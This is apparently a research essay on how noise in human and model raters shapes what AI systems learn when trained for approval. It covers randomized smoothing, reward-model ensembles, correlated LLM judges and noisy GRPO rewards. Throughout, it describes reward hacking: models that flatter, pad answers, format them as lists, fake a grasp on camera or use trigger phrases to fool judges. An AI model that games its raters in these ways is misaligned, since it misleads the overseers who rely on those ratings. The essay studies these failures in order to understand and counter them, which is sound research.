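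The result applies to any function that takes values between 0 and 1, such as the chance that an attentive rater clicks thumbs-up. Let $A$ be the blurred version of that function, with Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, give a short proof that, for any two responses $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(A(x')) - \Phi^{-1}(A(x))\big| \le \frac{\|x' - x\|}{\sigma}.$$

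Here $\|x' - x\|$ is the distance between the responses, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. It takes 50% to 0, 84% to 1 and 99.9% to 3.

An edit of length $\sigma/10$ can therefore raise expected approval from 50% to at most 54%, an edit of length $\sigma$ to at most 84%, and one of length $3\sigma$ to at most 99.9%. Without noise, an arbitrarily small edit might raise approval from 0 to 100%.

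The proof asks how steeply $A$ can rise at a point where its value is $p$. If $Z$ is a standard Gaussian draw and $u$ is the direction of the edit, the rate of rise is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[s(x + \sigma Z)\,(Z \cdot u)\big],$$

where $Z \cdot u$ measures how far the draw falls in the direction of the edit. Approval of draws that fall ahead of $x$ adds to the rise, and approval of draws that fall behind subtracts from it. For a given average $p$, the steepest rise therefore comes from a rater who approves of everything beyond some flat boundary and nothing before it. For that rater the rate is $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))/\sigma$, where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve. Converting $A$ with $\Phi^{-1}$ divides the rate by $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, which leaves $1/\sigma$.

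The rater in this worst case has an extremely broad weakness, because once a response crosses the boundary, she approves of it however much further it goes. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing doesn't change the decisions of a classifier with a flat boundary like this. Narrow exploits fall far short of the limit. If a trick wins certain approval within $0.1\sigma$ of one point and none elsewhere, its expected approval in one dimension is at most 8%, which is the highest chance that the noise lands inside that range.

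The guarantee also explains why an attack that averages over the noise, such as EOT, can't undo the protection. EOT broke many randomized defences because small alterations could still change their average output a lot. Randomized smoothing has a proven limit on that change, so better averaging only brings an attacker closer to the limit. Salman and colleagues attacked smoothed classifiers by averaging over up to 128 noisy copies at each step. Their attack grew stronger with more copies but didn't noticeably improve beyond 128.

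Cohen and colleagues smoothed a classifier with $\sigma = 0.25$, and it labelled 67% of ImageNet images correctly. For 49% of the images, the label was correct and they could certify, with high confidence, that no edit of length 0.5 or less would change it. An edit twice that long could change 100 pixels by about a tenth of their range. Salman and colleagues raised the 49% to 56% by training the classifier on images they had altered to fool its smoothed version. In 2024, *Certified PEFTSmoothing* still described randomized smoothing as the state-of-the-art method for certifying classifiers against edits measured by this kind of distance.

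The noise is much larger than the edits it neutralizes. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 color values, and noise of 0.25 on each has a typical total length of about 97, while the edit covered by the guarantee measures 0.5 on the same scale. An adversarial edit works because it changes thousands of pixels in a coordinated pattern. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the larger random changes drown it out.

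The bound barely limits large changes of content. At a distance of $3\sigma$, it already permits approval to rise from 50% to 99.9%. A model that rewrites a plain answer as flattery changes much more than a comma, and it may move far beyond the range in which the bound restricts anything. The bound also limits the extra approval that an honest correction can earn just as strictly as the extra approval from a trick.

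For text, the bound would also require a suitable measure of distance. Gaussian noise on pixels protects against small changes to pixels, but people's errors in reading text don't take that form. A similar argument could apply to raters who skip or confuse words, but the distance would then have to count skipped or confused words.

### Searches that settle in flat regions

Blurring also affects searches that no one designed as a defence. Evolution strategies, for example, train a neural network without computing its gradients directly. At each step a program makes many copies of the network with small random changes to the parameters, tests every copy and shifts the parameters toward the changes that worked best. Choromanski, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization*, write the objective of this search as

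$$F_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[F(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)],$$

where $F$ is the network's performance, $\theta$ its parameters and $\varepsilon$ a Gaussian draw. This is the blurring formula again, with parameters in place of wording. Choromanski and colleagues note that the best value of $F_\sigma$ can't exceed the best value of $F$, and that the blurred objective tends to lead the search to flatter solutions.

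Evolution strategies can contain both score noise and perception noise. Independent zero-mean errors in testing a network act like score noise and leave the average step unchanged. The random changes to the parameters act like perception noise and change the objective the search is climbing.

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, tested whether this difference matters. They trained simulated humanoid robots to walk using evolution strategies, a genetic algorithm, or TRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that doesn't perturb parameters, until each robot scored about 6,000 points. They then made 1,000 randomly changed copies of each network, which had about 167,000 parameters, and compared the median copy's score with the original's. Networks from evolution strategies kept significantly more of their performance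 than networks from either of the other methods. Earlier researchers had chosen the noise level for performance, not robustness.

The experiment supports the view that a blurred objective favours robust solutions, but the noise can't be the whole explanation. TRPO's networks were significantly more robust than the genetic algorithm's, even though, of the two, only the genetic algorithm changed parameters at random during training. The genetic algorithm's changes were also about a ninth the size of those in evolution strategies, because larger ones destabilized its training.

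Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, doubt that blurring explains why evolution strategies succeed. They prove that, as the number of parameters grows, evolution strategies take nearly the same steps as finite differences, a way of estimating a slope by comparing nearby points. When the noise is small, both methods follow the ordinary gradient, and the blurring has almost no effect. They think evolution strategies are unlikely to work well at noise levels where they depart from that gradient. The walking robots are some evidence against this view, since evolution strategies did produce networks with different properties.

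Work on language models also shows that the amount of noise matters. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) extended the method to models with billions of parameters. They prove that, for a broad class of objectives, the method's steps converge to the ordinary gradient if the noise on each parameter shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of parameters. So noise alone doesn't make a search prefer robust solutions. Noise in raters' judgments can also be too small to help. In the example with three peaks, noise of size 0.01 lowers the narrow exploit only from 10 to 9.95, and it still ranks first.

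Biologists call a similar effect survival of the flattest. Wilke and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2001, in experiments with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* describes how the researchers bred two organisms from a common ancestor, one adapted to a low mutation rate and the other to a high one, and made them compete. The organism adapted to the low rate was fitter, but the other, which was more robust, won as the mutation rate rose.

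Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a fast organism makes ten copies of itself in the time a slow one makes six. At a low mutation rate, 95% of the fast organism's copies and 99% of the slow one's survive, so the fast organism leads by 9.5 surviving copies to 5.9. At a high rate, 30% of the fast organism's copies and 80% of the slow one's survive, so the slow organism leads by 4.8 to 3. Mutation spreads each organism's descendants over nearby genomes, so a lineage's success depends on how well those genomes do on average.

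Researchers later extended these experiments to viruses that infect bacteria, according to *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* reports a similar pattern in neural networks that copy themselves with errors. During the experiment, lethal mutations became rarer and nearly harmless ones became more common.

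The effect has limits in biology too. *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems* notes that the flattest type doesn't win if it replicates too slowly compared with the fittest. In *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, simulated populations on steep peaks won every contest but one against populations on flat peaks. The exception was a steep population whose error threshold, the mutation rate at which it can no longer maintain itself, was very close to the mutation rate in the contest. By analogy, a narrow exploit can survive moderate noise if it earns enough extra approval.

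*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* argues that robustness is a component of fitness at high mutation rates, so natural selection still favours the fittest, and "flattest" should not be treated as the opposite of "fittest". The same reasoning reconciles blurring with the proof about zero-mean noise. Training still favours the response with the highest expected approval, but when raters misperceive what they read, expected approval depends partly on robustness.

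Noise visibly filters out narrow exploits when researchers optimize images against a classifier. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes how to find out what a unit inside an image classifier responds to. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the unit respond more strongly. Without further constraints, meaningless fine patterns dominate the image, and they seem closely related to adversarial examples. These patterns fade if the program randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image before each step, and even small changes seem to be very effective. The patterns depend on exact alignment with the network's internal grid, so a slight shift plausibly disrupts them but leaves an eye or a patch of fur intact.

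Of the three parallels, this one is the closest to a model optimized for approval. The optimized object is an input to a judge with exploitable quirks, and random changes to the input stop many of the exploits from working. But the judge is a machine, and engineers chose the random changes because they worked. An exploit can also survive such changes, as Athalye and colleagues' turtle did.

### The price of blurring

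The filter acts only on a peak's width, so it flattens narrow merits along with narrow exploits. Some of the best answers are narrow. A mathematical proof may fail if one sign changes, and a dosage is dangerous if the reader mistakes milligrams for grams. Suppose a precise answer has height 9 and width 0.2, while a vague one has height 5 and width 3. An attentive rater prefers the precise answer. With perception noise of size 1, the precise answer's expected approval falls to 1.77, against 4.74 for the vague one. Training on hurried raters would then favour answers that are hard to misread over precise ones that need careful reading.

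Adding noise makes image classifiers less accurate. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, raising the noise from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1.0 made it possible to certify larger edits but reduced ordinary accuracy from 67% to 57% and then to 44%. Noise that hides an attacker's pattern also hides details that distinguish dog breeds. *Feature Visualization* mentions the same drawback for methods that blur an image directly as they optimize it, because the blur discourages genuine edges along with the meaningless patterns.

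Searches can miss good solutions for this reason. Lehman and colleagues built an artificial landscape with a path that rises steadily but narrows toward the top. A search with little noise followed the path a long way, but one with more noise stopped early because too many of its random copies fell off the sides. Biologists describe a similar case, in which populations with high mutation rates can't stay on a higher but narrower peak. *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy* calls this a tragedy and reports that changing how genes interact can make organisms robust enough to avoid it.

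Blurring can even create a winner that no attentive judge would choose. Another of Lehman and colleagues' landscapes is a ring of high scores around a hole where the score is zero, the lowest possible. A search with enough noise settled in the middle of the hole because its randomly varied copies landed on the ring. Similarly, an ambiguous answer could please raters because each of them takes it to mean something slightly different, though an attentive reader would notice that it makes no definite claim.

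A one-dimensional example from Starnes and colleagues shows the same thing. They minimize $f(x) = x^4 - 2x^2 + \cos(2\pi x)$, which has its two lowest points near $-0.5$ and $0.5$ and a ridge between them at zero. Gaussian noise of size 0.6 almost eliminates the ripples from the cosine term, as intended, but it also merges the two valleys into one, whose lowest point is at zero, where the ridge was.

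Ignoring small features sometimes helps a search find the best solution. Lehman and colleagues tested searches on a landscape where a series of small peaks interrupted the climb. The search with heavy noise passed over all of them and reached the highest region, while the one with very little noise stopped at the first. Zhang, Tran and Zhang (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with a Directional-Gaussian-Smoothing Evolution Strategy*, used wide smoothing so that the search would follow the large-scale trend in the reward rather than local fluctuations. They report that this reduced the number of training iterations on several standard control problems.

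Optimizers can recover some of the lost detail by reducing the noise as the search proceeds. Starnes and colleagues describe methods that first blur the objective heavily to find a promising region, then reduce the blur in stages. A developer could imitate this by training first on quick judgments and later on careful ones, which might guide a model to a broad region of good answers before rewarding precision within it. But careful judgments would also restore the full value of any narrow exploit in that region.

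## The case that averaging over raters favours exploits that work on everyone

Smoothing weakens any trick that depends on exact conditions, including who the rater is. A joke that wins over one person in fifty adds little to the average score of a large pool, while a confident tone that wins over forty in fifty keeps most of its effect. On the pessimistic view of noise, a search against many raters therefore discards tricks that work on a few people and keeps those that work on nearly everyone, and hiring more raters doesn't weaken the tricks that remain.

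### Shared and personal error

Suppose rater $i$ gives response $y$ the score

$$a_i(y) = q(y) + b(y) + e_i(y),$$

where $q(y)$ and $b(y)$ are, as before, the true quality and the raters' average error, and $e_i(y)$ is rater $i$'s personal error, which averages to zero over the pool. If personal errors are independent and have spread $\sigma$, averaging $n$ raters reduces that spread to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ but leaves $b(y)$ as it was.

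Now suppose a model writes $N$ responses of equal quality and keeps the one with the highest score. The winner's score will be too high, since a favourable error is what made it win. Let $M$ be the expected value of the largest of $N$ Gaussian errors with spread $s$. For any positive $t$,

$$e^{tM} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t \max}\big] \le N e^{t^2 s^2/2}.$$

The left inequality holds because an average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. The right one holds because the largest of $N$ positive numbers can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms gives $M \le (\ln N)/t + ts^2/2$, and the best choice of $t$ turns this into

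$$M \le s\sqrt{2 \ln N}.$$

For a million responses, the factor $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ is 5.26. The exact average is about 4.86, so the formula overstates the false gain by about 8%, but it is easier to work with.

A single rater whose personal errors have a spread of 1 produces a false gain of about 5.3 points. Averaging over a hundred raters reduces this to 0.53, and averaging over ten thousand reduces it to 0.05. An error that all raters share, with a spread of 0.3, produces a false gain of about 1.6 points with any number of raters. With more than about eleven raters, the shared error produces the larger false gain.

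| Raters | False gain from personal error alone | From shared error alone | From both together | Shared error in the combined winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.26 | 1.58 | 5.49 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 1.58 | 1.66 | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

The last column gives the best numerical argument for the pessimistic view. When both errors are present, each contributes to the winner's false gain in proportion to its variance. With one rater, the search mostly finds responses that suit her in particular, and only 0.45 points of the false gain would carry over to other raters. With a hundred raters, the total false gain is much smaller, but the part that carries over is more than three times as large.

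But averaging also helps the search find good responses in the same way. If true quality also varies, with a spread of 1, the winner's quality is about 3.6 points above average with one rater and 5.0 with a hundred. Its shared error rises from 0.33 to 0.45. Both grow by 38%, so averaging doesn't shift the balance between quality and exploits. This result depends on Gaussian errors, which rarely take extreme values. If a few responses had a shared error far beyond the usual spread, averaging could reveal an exploit that a single rater's noise would have hidden.

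### Tricks that carry over to new judges

In a stronger version of the argument, searching against many judges at once produces tricks that also work on judges who took no part in the search. Suppose 99% of the tricks available to a model are private ones that each fool 10% of judges, and 1% are broad ones that each fool 90%. A trick that has fooled one randomly chosen judge is probably private and has a 17% chance of fooling the next. If it has fooled five, it is almost certainly broad and has a 90% chance of fooling a sixth.

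Attacks on image classifiers show the same pattern. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, altered 100 photographs to fool one of five networks and then tested them on the others. Very small alterations fooled that network but carried over poorly to the rest. With larger ones, averaging about 23 steps on the 255-step pixel scale, the other networks labelled at most 39% of the photographs correctly. However, when the attack aimed for a particular wrong label, the other networks almost never gave it.

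Liu and colleagues then attacked several networks together. As *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of such attacks, writes the method, the attacker looks for the altered image $x'$ that minimizes

$$-\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i J_i(x')\Big) + \lambda \|x' - x\|.$$

Here $J_i(x')$ is the probability that network $i$ gives to the chosen wrong label, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. This method is similar to EOT, but it averages over different networks instead of random croppings. A network outside the group also gave a large proportion of the resulting images their chosen wrong label. Some also fooled Clarifai, a commercial service whose model, training data and list of labels the researchers didn't know.

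Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles, so the change that most quickly fooled one network did little to another. But the boundaries at which the networks switched from one label to another lined up well, and *Adversarial Examples* (2018), another survey, gives this as the reason that an attack on one network carries over to others. If we think of each network as a rater, the quickest way to fool a rater was specific to that rater, but largely the same inputs fooled different raters.

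Later attacks confirmed the result on harder targets. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) reports that images built to fool four ordinary networks also fooled eight defended ones 82% of the time on average. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) reports that attacking a group of networks also helps fool classifiers for quite different pictures, such as birds, cars and aircraft.

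The evidence for language models is newer and less direct. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models trained against judges that reason before scoring also learned to fool the gold judge, which stood in for the truth. The models' outputs won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test. Empty reasoning phrases and single symbols also fool judges from several companies, at average rates from 6.0% for OpenAI's o1 to 80.6% for one Llama model. These results show that some tricks carry over between judges, but not that training against a larger panel makes this more likely. Gupta and Joshi note that researchers have yet to test methods for combining correlated judges inside reinforcement learning.

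### Averaging reward models

Researchers have, however, trained language models against groups of reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. To avoid the cost of human ratings, they used a much larger reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. In one version they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, because people often disagree at about that rate. They then generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. This is the selection problem above with a factor of 4.3 instead of 5.3.

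Coste and colleagues compared the average of the five scores with two more cautious rules. One took the lowest score, and the other subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

$$R(y) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} r_i(y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big(r_i(y)\big).$$

All three rules improved on a single reward model, by up to about 75% when labels were noisy. But with noisy labels, selecting hard on the plain average eventually lowered true quality, while the cautious rules showed no such decline. Averaging five models reduces independent errors only to 45% of their size, and it keeps a fifth of any one model's large mistake. The lowest of the five scores is too high only if all five models overrate the answer.

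With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented the decline only when combined with a small drift penalty, which they didn't need when choosing among finished answers. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

Cautious rules miss errors that every reward model in a group shares. If every member overrates long answers, the lowest score is also too high, and there is no disagreement to penalize. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found several errors of this kind. They trained five language models from scratch with different seeds and made five reward models from each. Groups built from different starting models were more robust than groups built from one. On a summarization task, the summaries chosen by averaging a mixed group's scores beat those of the untuned model 90% of the time, compared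 with 87.3% for a group built from one starting model and 85.3% for a single reward model.

Even the mixed groups rewarded tricks that Eisenstein and colleagues could spot by hand. About 8% of the assistant answers in the human comparisons were lists, but after training, roughly half of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because making fewer claims reduces the chance of error. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes answers far from the human comparisons, into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

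The lists also show that a trick can sway the average without working on every reward model. Only three of the five reward models raised the share of lists to about half when used alone, but the average of all five did too. The original raters had shown no preference for lists, which were equally common among the answers they chose and the ones they rejected. So reward models can share an error that people don't, and a fresh panel of people might have caught this one.

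Later work has mostly tried to reduce the compute that such groups of reward models need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives three reward models a shared body and separate final layers. It uses only three because earlier work found no gain from four or five when total compute was held fixed. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists further variants, including one that averages the reward models' parameters. Models that share more parts probably also share more errors, so these methods may reduce the protection against broad exploits.

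### How many votes a panel is worth

Correlation between errors gives a rough measure of how much averaging can achieve. If $n$ judges make errors of equal spread and the average correlation between any two is $\rho$, their average score varies as much as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. However many judges join, this number never exceeds $1/\rho$. In the million-response example, the shared error makes up 0.09 of a total variance of 1.09, so the correlation is only 0.083. That is already enough to limit the largest pool to the worth of twelve independent raters.

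Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation among nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Any number of similar judges would be equivalent to at most 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected if the judges were independent.

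Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, and pairs from different families averaged 0.39. Kohli also tried combining the votes in more sophisticated ways, by weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating each judge's typical mistakes, but the best stable method closed only 11% of the gap to independent voting.

Newer and better judges share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of chatbot answers. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three worth 1.41 independent votes. A group of six recent models was worth 1.88 votes, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.83. Despite its greater independence, the mixed group of eleven was less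 accurate by majority vote on the same pairs, at 91.5% compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges.

Kohli estimates that people are more independent, with ten human labels worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kind of task. By the same formula, a human pool of any size would be worth no more than roughly 6 to 12. But Kohli treats the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct answer, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct. The estimate therefore leaves out the errors most people share, which matter most for broad exploits.

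A low number of effective votes doesn't prove that an exploit exists. Judges may all fail on the same question because it is hard, and a model may not be able to write an answer that reproduces the failure. But Kohli measured difficulty by human disagreement about an item, and this explained only a small part of the shared error, so many shared mistakes have other causes. A model might learn to trigger some of them.

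### Random mistakes and regular ones

Writers on AI safety have long disagreed about whether people's errors are mostly shared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, holds that human raters make regular, predictable errors that have short descriptions. A model that learns exactly what raters approve of also learns those errors, and a strong enough search for approval ends in the cases where raters make them. The standard illustration is a robot hand, trained on human judgments in a 2017 experiment, that learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. Everyone who watched the video saw the same illusion, so additional raters would have approved just as readily.

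The opposing argument starts from an experiment that David Rolnick and colleagues published the same year. They trained networks on pictures of handwritten digits, and the networks still performed well with twenty random labels for every correct one. If the random labels fall evenly on the ten digits, the correct digit receives three of every 21 labels and each wrong digit receives two, so a network that learns the most common label is right. In Zack Davis's dialogue *and all the shoggoths merely players*, an optimistic character asks why biased human ratings shouldn't likewise cause only a small loss of performance.

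In the debate beneath the dialogue, critics pointed out that Rolnick and colleagues had never let a wrong label become more common than the right one. When the two were equally common, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. On this reading, the networks learned whichever label was most common. Yudkowsky fears the same outcome where most raters are wrong. A defender of the optimistic view answered that mislabelling a digit often, but not most of the time, is also a regular error with a short description, and that it did little damage.

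Both arguments are sound, but for different kinds of error. Rolnick and colleagues' result applies when the correct answer is still the most common label on every item, which is usually true of errors particular to individual raters once there are enough labels. Yudkowsky's argument applies to errors that raters share and that depend on what the response contains.

The defender's answer is less reassuring for chatbots than for digit classifiers. A digit classifier reports only its most likely label, so an error affects the output only if the wrong label comes first. A reward model learns a degree of approval, so a bias in a minority of raters can still change its scores. Suppose a flattering opening sways 40% of raters and the rest choose at random between two equally good answers. The flattering answer then wins 70% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher and training makes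 it more common. Rolnick and colleagues also tested their networks on ordinary digits, whereas a search for approval selects the responses on which the judge is most wrong.

Both sides also drew on experiments in which OpenAI trained a strong model on a weaker model's labels. One critic estimated that the strong model got 34% of some language questions wrong, and that on 28% of the questions it repeated the weak model's mistake. Another participant objected that two models will often fail on the same hard questions even if neither learns from the other, so not all of that overlap was copying. The overlap also shrank as the gap in ability grew. This is some evidence that a capable learner doesn't absorb every regular error of its teacher, though it doesn't show what happens once the learner is rewarded for triggering one.

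Later reinforcement learning experiments, summarized in a survey by Gupta and Joshi, compared the two kinds of error more directly. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and their model still reached 72.0% on a standard test, against 75.9% with correct rewards. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this drop, because the model received more reward for answering correctly. How often an exploit works on the judges therefore matters as much as whether the error is systematic.

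### Whether noise makes matters worse

In the calculation, moving from one rater to a hundred cuts the total false gain from 5.5 points to 1.7 and helps the search find better responses, so it doesn't show that a varied pool of raters is worse than one steady rater. Noise may only change which exploit wins, as it did in the example with three peaks. To show that this change is for the worse, one would also have to show that a broad exploit does more damage than the narrow one it replaces, or that it is harder to catch.

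One reason to expect the second is that developers often check a model by showing its answers to new raters. In the table's example, a response that won with one rater scores 5.5 points too high. A large pool of new raters would reduce that error to 0.45, a drop large enough to warn the developer. For a response that won with a hundred raters, the error falls only from 1.66 to 1.50, because the search has in effect already tested it on many raters. The check then looks reassuring even though nearly all of the false gain remains.

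Overseers have other ways of noticing exploits, some of which work better on broad ones. A habit that works on almost every rater tends to spread through a model's answers, where overseers can detect it with simple counts. Eisenstein and colleagues needed to measure only the length of summaries and the share of lists. By contrast, an exploit that appears in one answer in a thousand has less than a 10% chance of turning up in a sample of 100. Gupta and Joshi also describe an automated auditor that had no information about the judge and still flagged all six hacked training runs it examined. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, images that fooled several networks needed larger alterations than images that fooled one. If the same holds for text, a broad exploit incurs a larger drift penalty and is easier to notice.

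But an exploit that works on every rater may still be rare among a model's answers. A false step in a proof might get past every hurried reader yet work on only one problem, so it wouldn't show up in average length or format. Overseers also need to avoid the raters' error, which is easier if they can read slowly, check a claim or look from a second camera. If people make the mistake even with time and tools, overseers would approve the exploit too.

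## Whether noise changes what a model learns when the average score stays the same

A training run takes some hundreds or thousands of steps, each based on a few answers with one noisy score apiece rather than on true average scores. Zero-mean noise doesn't change which response is best, but a run can end far from that response, and where it ends depends on the updates made along the way. Two kinds of answer with the same average score can gain probability at different rates if one has noisier scores or if the update rule handles noisy scores unevenly.

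Most experiments on this question come from mathematics and programming, where an automatic checker marks each answer and researchers can add errors of a known size. The usual update rule there is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one question, the checker gives each a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm turns the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

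Answers with positive advantages become more likely, and the others less likely. Subtracting the mean removes any amount added equally to every reward in the group. Dividing by the standard deviation is nonlinear, so errors that average to zero in the rewards may not average to zero in the advantages.

### Random flips of right-or-wrong rewards

Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho^-$, whatever else the answer contains. If $r^*$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, Gupta and Joshi give the average reward as

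$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*.$$

Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant $\rho^+$ and leaves the original signal multiplied by $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers ($\rho^+ = 0.1$) and rejects 20% of right ones ($\rho^- = 0.2$), wrong answers average 0.1, right answers average 0.8, and the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7. At $J = 0$, right and wrong answers earn the same on average, so the model has nothing to learn from. When $J$ is negative, wrong answers earn more on average, so training favours them.

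A flip can only lower a right answer's reward or raise a wrong one's, so flips aren't strictly zero-mean noise. They bring the answers' average rewards closer together, and the remaining randomness around those averages is zero-mean. As long as $J$ is positive, the averages keep their order, so the best answer stays the best.

The squeeze matters when training includes a drift penalty, because it reduces the reward but not the penalty. Maximizing $J\,\mathbb{E}[r^*] - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the same as maximizing $\mathbb{E}[r^*] - (\lambda/J) D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, so flips have the same effect as raising the penalty's weight from $\lambda$ to $\lambda/J$. At the optimum, the odds of a right answer are the starting model's odds multiplied by $e^{J/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.25$, a model that starts at 20% right reaches 93% with a perfect checker but only 73% with $J = 0.6$, however long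 it trains. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, similarly prove that under GRPO with a drift penalty, a noisy run settles at a strictly lower success rate than a clean one, though still above the starting model's.

They also show that GRPO's division changes the size of the loss. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the noisy rewards average $\mu = \rho^+ + Jp$, and the normalized gap between right and wrong answers is

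$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}.$$

If raters reject 20% of right answers and accept 20% of wrong ones, $J = 0.6$. The gap then shrinks to 60% of its clean size on a question that the model gets right half the time. It shrinks to 41% on a question that the model gets right a tenth of the time, because false acceptances among the many wrong answers widen the spread of rewards. It also shrinks to 41% on a question that the model gets right nine times in ten, because false rejections widen the spread. The gap therefore shrinks most on very hard and very easy questions.

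*Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested the effect of $J$ without a drift penalty by fine-tuning a model with 3 billion parameters on 10,239 programming problems and flipping the checker's verdicts independently. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model improved when $J$ was positive, learned nothing when it was zero and collapsed when it was negative. The type of error also mattered. At $J = 0.3$, the model solved 16.0% of the test problems when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% with no errors. Dividing by the spread of rewards may explain part of the difference between the two error types, because on questions the model usually gets wrong, false acceptances widen the spread more than false rejections do, which makes the advantages smaller.

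The most striking tolerance appeared when Lv and colleagues reversed rewards on 40% of questions, where $J$ is only 0.2. Their Qwen model started at 4.82% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and finished within four points of the score it reached with clean rewards. With 50% reversed, where $J$ is zero, it learned nothing. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed only 30%, even though a $J$ of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered the scores of El Mansouri and colleagues' models by anywhere from 0.2 to 30.7 points. Those runs had a fixed length and a drift penalty but no clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one update can move a probability. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

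### Flips of one answer and flips of a whole group

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, held the average reward fixed and varied only which errors occurred together. They trained models on short Python exercises with three tests each, and the reward was the share of tests an answer passed. They flipped test results with probability 10% in four ways. In each case, an answer that truly passes a share $r$ of its tests earns $0.1 + 0.8r$ on average.

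| What each flip reversed | Best score, Qwen3 8B | Best score, GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Every result for every answer in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's result for every answer in the group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test's result for one answer | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors shared by the whole group lowered performance by about a point or less, while errors that affected one answer at a time lowered it by three to five points. The exact sizes are uncertain because most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, but errors in single answers did more harm in both models.

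Reversing every result in a group turns each reward $r_i$ into $1 - r_i$, which changes the sign of every advantage but not its size. If 10% of groups are flipped, the average advantage is $0.9A_i - 0.1A_i = 0.8A_i$, so every answer still moves in the right direction on average.

Errors in single answers, by contrast, can keep pushing a model on exercises it has already mastered. Suppose all eight answers in a group are right. If the checker accepts all eight or rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. If it rejects only one, that answer gets an advantage of $-2.65$ and the others get $+0.38$ each. At a flip rate of 10% per answer, 57% of such groups contain at least one error. The resulting pushes average to zero over the answers, but each is as strong as a push from a real mistake. These pushes probably account for some of the damage.

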